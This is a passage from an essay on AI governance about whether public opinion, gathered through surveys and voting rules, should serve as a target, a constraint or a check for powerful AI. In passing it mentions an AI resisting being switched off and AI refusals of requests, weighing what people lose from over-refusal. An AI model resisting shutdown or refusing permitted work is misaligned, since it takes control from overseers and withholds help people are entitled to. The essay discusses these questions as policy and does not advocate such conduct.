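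Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to choose openly whose opinions to collect and how to combine them. For example, a jury could rank several chatbot responses, and the developer could combine the rankings with a published voting rule before training. On a contested question, the chatbot could present several answers that together represent people's views. Different communities could also have different AI systems, although those systems might conflict with each other.

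The strongest objection comes from Gabriel, who doubts that voting methods can settle the deeper questions, such as who gets a vote and how to compare one person's loss with another's gain. A vote on who should vote would raise the same question again. The best reply is that developers can't avoid combining preferences. A company that trains a reward model on thousands of people's comparisons is already using something like a Borda count, and has already decided whose comparisons to collect. Making those choices openly lets other people argue with them, even though it doesn't make them correct. The proposal is the most practical of the three because a company could adopt much of it now.

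### A target, a constraint or a check

Public wishes could influence powerful AI in three ways, which depend on the four premises to different degrees.

| Use | Example | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | An AI works towards the public's top priorities | All four premises | The AI pursues a vague or mistaken goal very effectively |
| Constraint | An AI may not do things that large majorities reject | Broad agreement on a few clear prohibitions | A majority restricts a minority |
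| Check on developers | A company must explain publicly why it departs from what people want | Reliable surveys and someone with power over the company | The company listens politely and changes nothing |

Making public wishes an AI's goals is the most demanding way to use them, and errors in measuring, combining and stating the wishes would add up. It could also lock in today's opinions. If a developer trained an AI on a 2026 survey and the AI then shaped the world for decades, people who changed their minds would need a way to change its goals. The risk is much smaller for a limited tool. A company could reasonably use polls to decide whether its next product should help with paperwork or drug discovery, because it can reverse a bad decision.

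Constraints require less agreement about what a good future looks like than goals do. Groups A, B and C could never settle on a top priority, but they might all agree that an AI shouldn't resist being switched off. Constraints still have to be precise, as shown by the question of what a "guaranteed" off switch means. They can also be oppressive. A developer shouldn't train an AI to refuse to help people because a majority disapproves of how they live, so there have to be rights that public opinion can't override.

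Letting the public add restrictions is also safer than letting it remove them. OpenAI's participants wanted chatbots to write political messages for particular audiences, and the company had a good reason to refuse. But if a company accepted only the public's restrictions, its AI would do very little, so it would also need to weigh what people lose when an AI refuses a request.

For the third use, an independent pollster could ask what people want from AI, and a regulator could require companies to publish where their plans differ from the answers and why. Nobody would have to turn wishes into training data. The surveys would need to be good, but they wouldn't have to produce a single ranking or a precise goal. If most people want companies to wait before building superintelligence, and companies build it anyway, the disagreement is worth making public even if nobody can say exactly how long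 people would wait.

Surveys do not oblige anyone to act. Tahaei and colleagues point out that they count only as "consultation", the fourth of eight rungs on a well-known ladder of citizen participation. Respondents have no control over how researchers interpret their answers or what a company does with them. Using surveys as a check works only if a legislature, regulator or court can act on the findings. With that backing, it is the best use of the current evidence, because it can work even when answers are vague, divided or likely to change.
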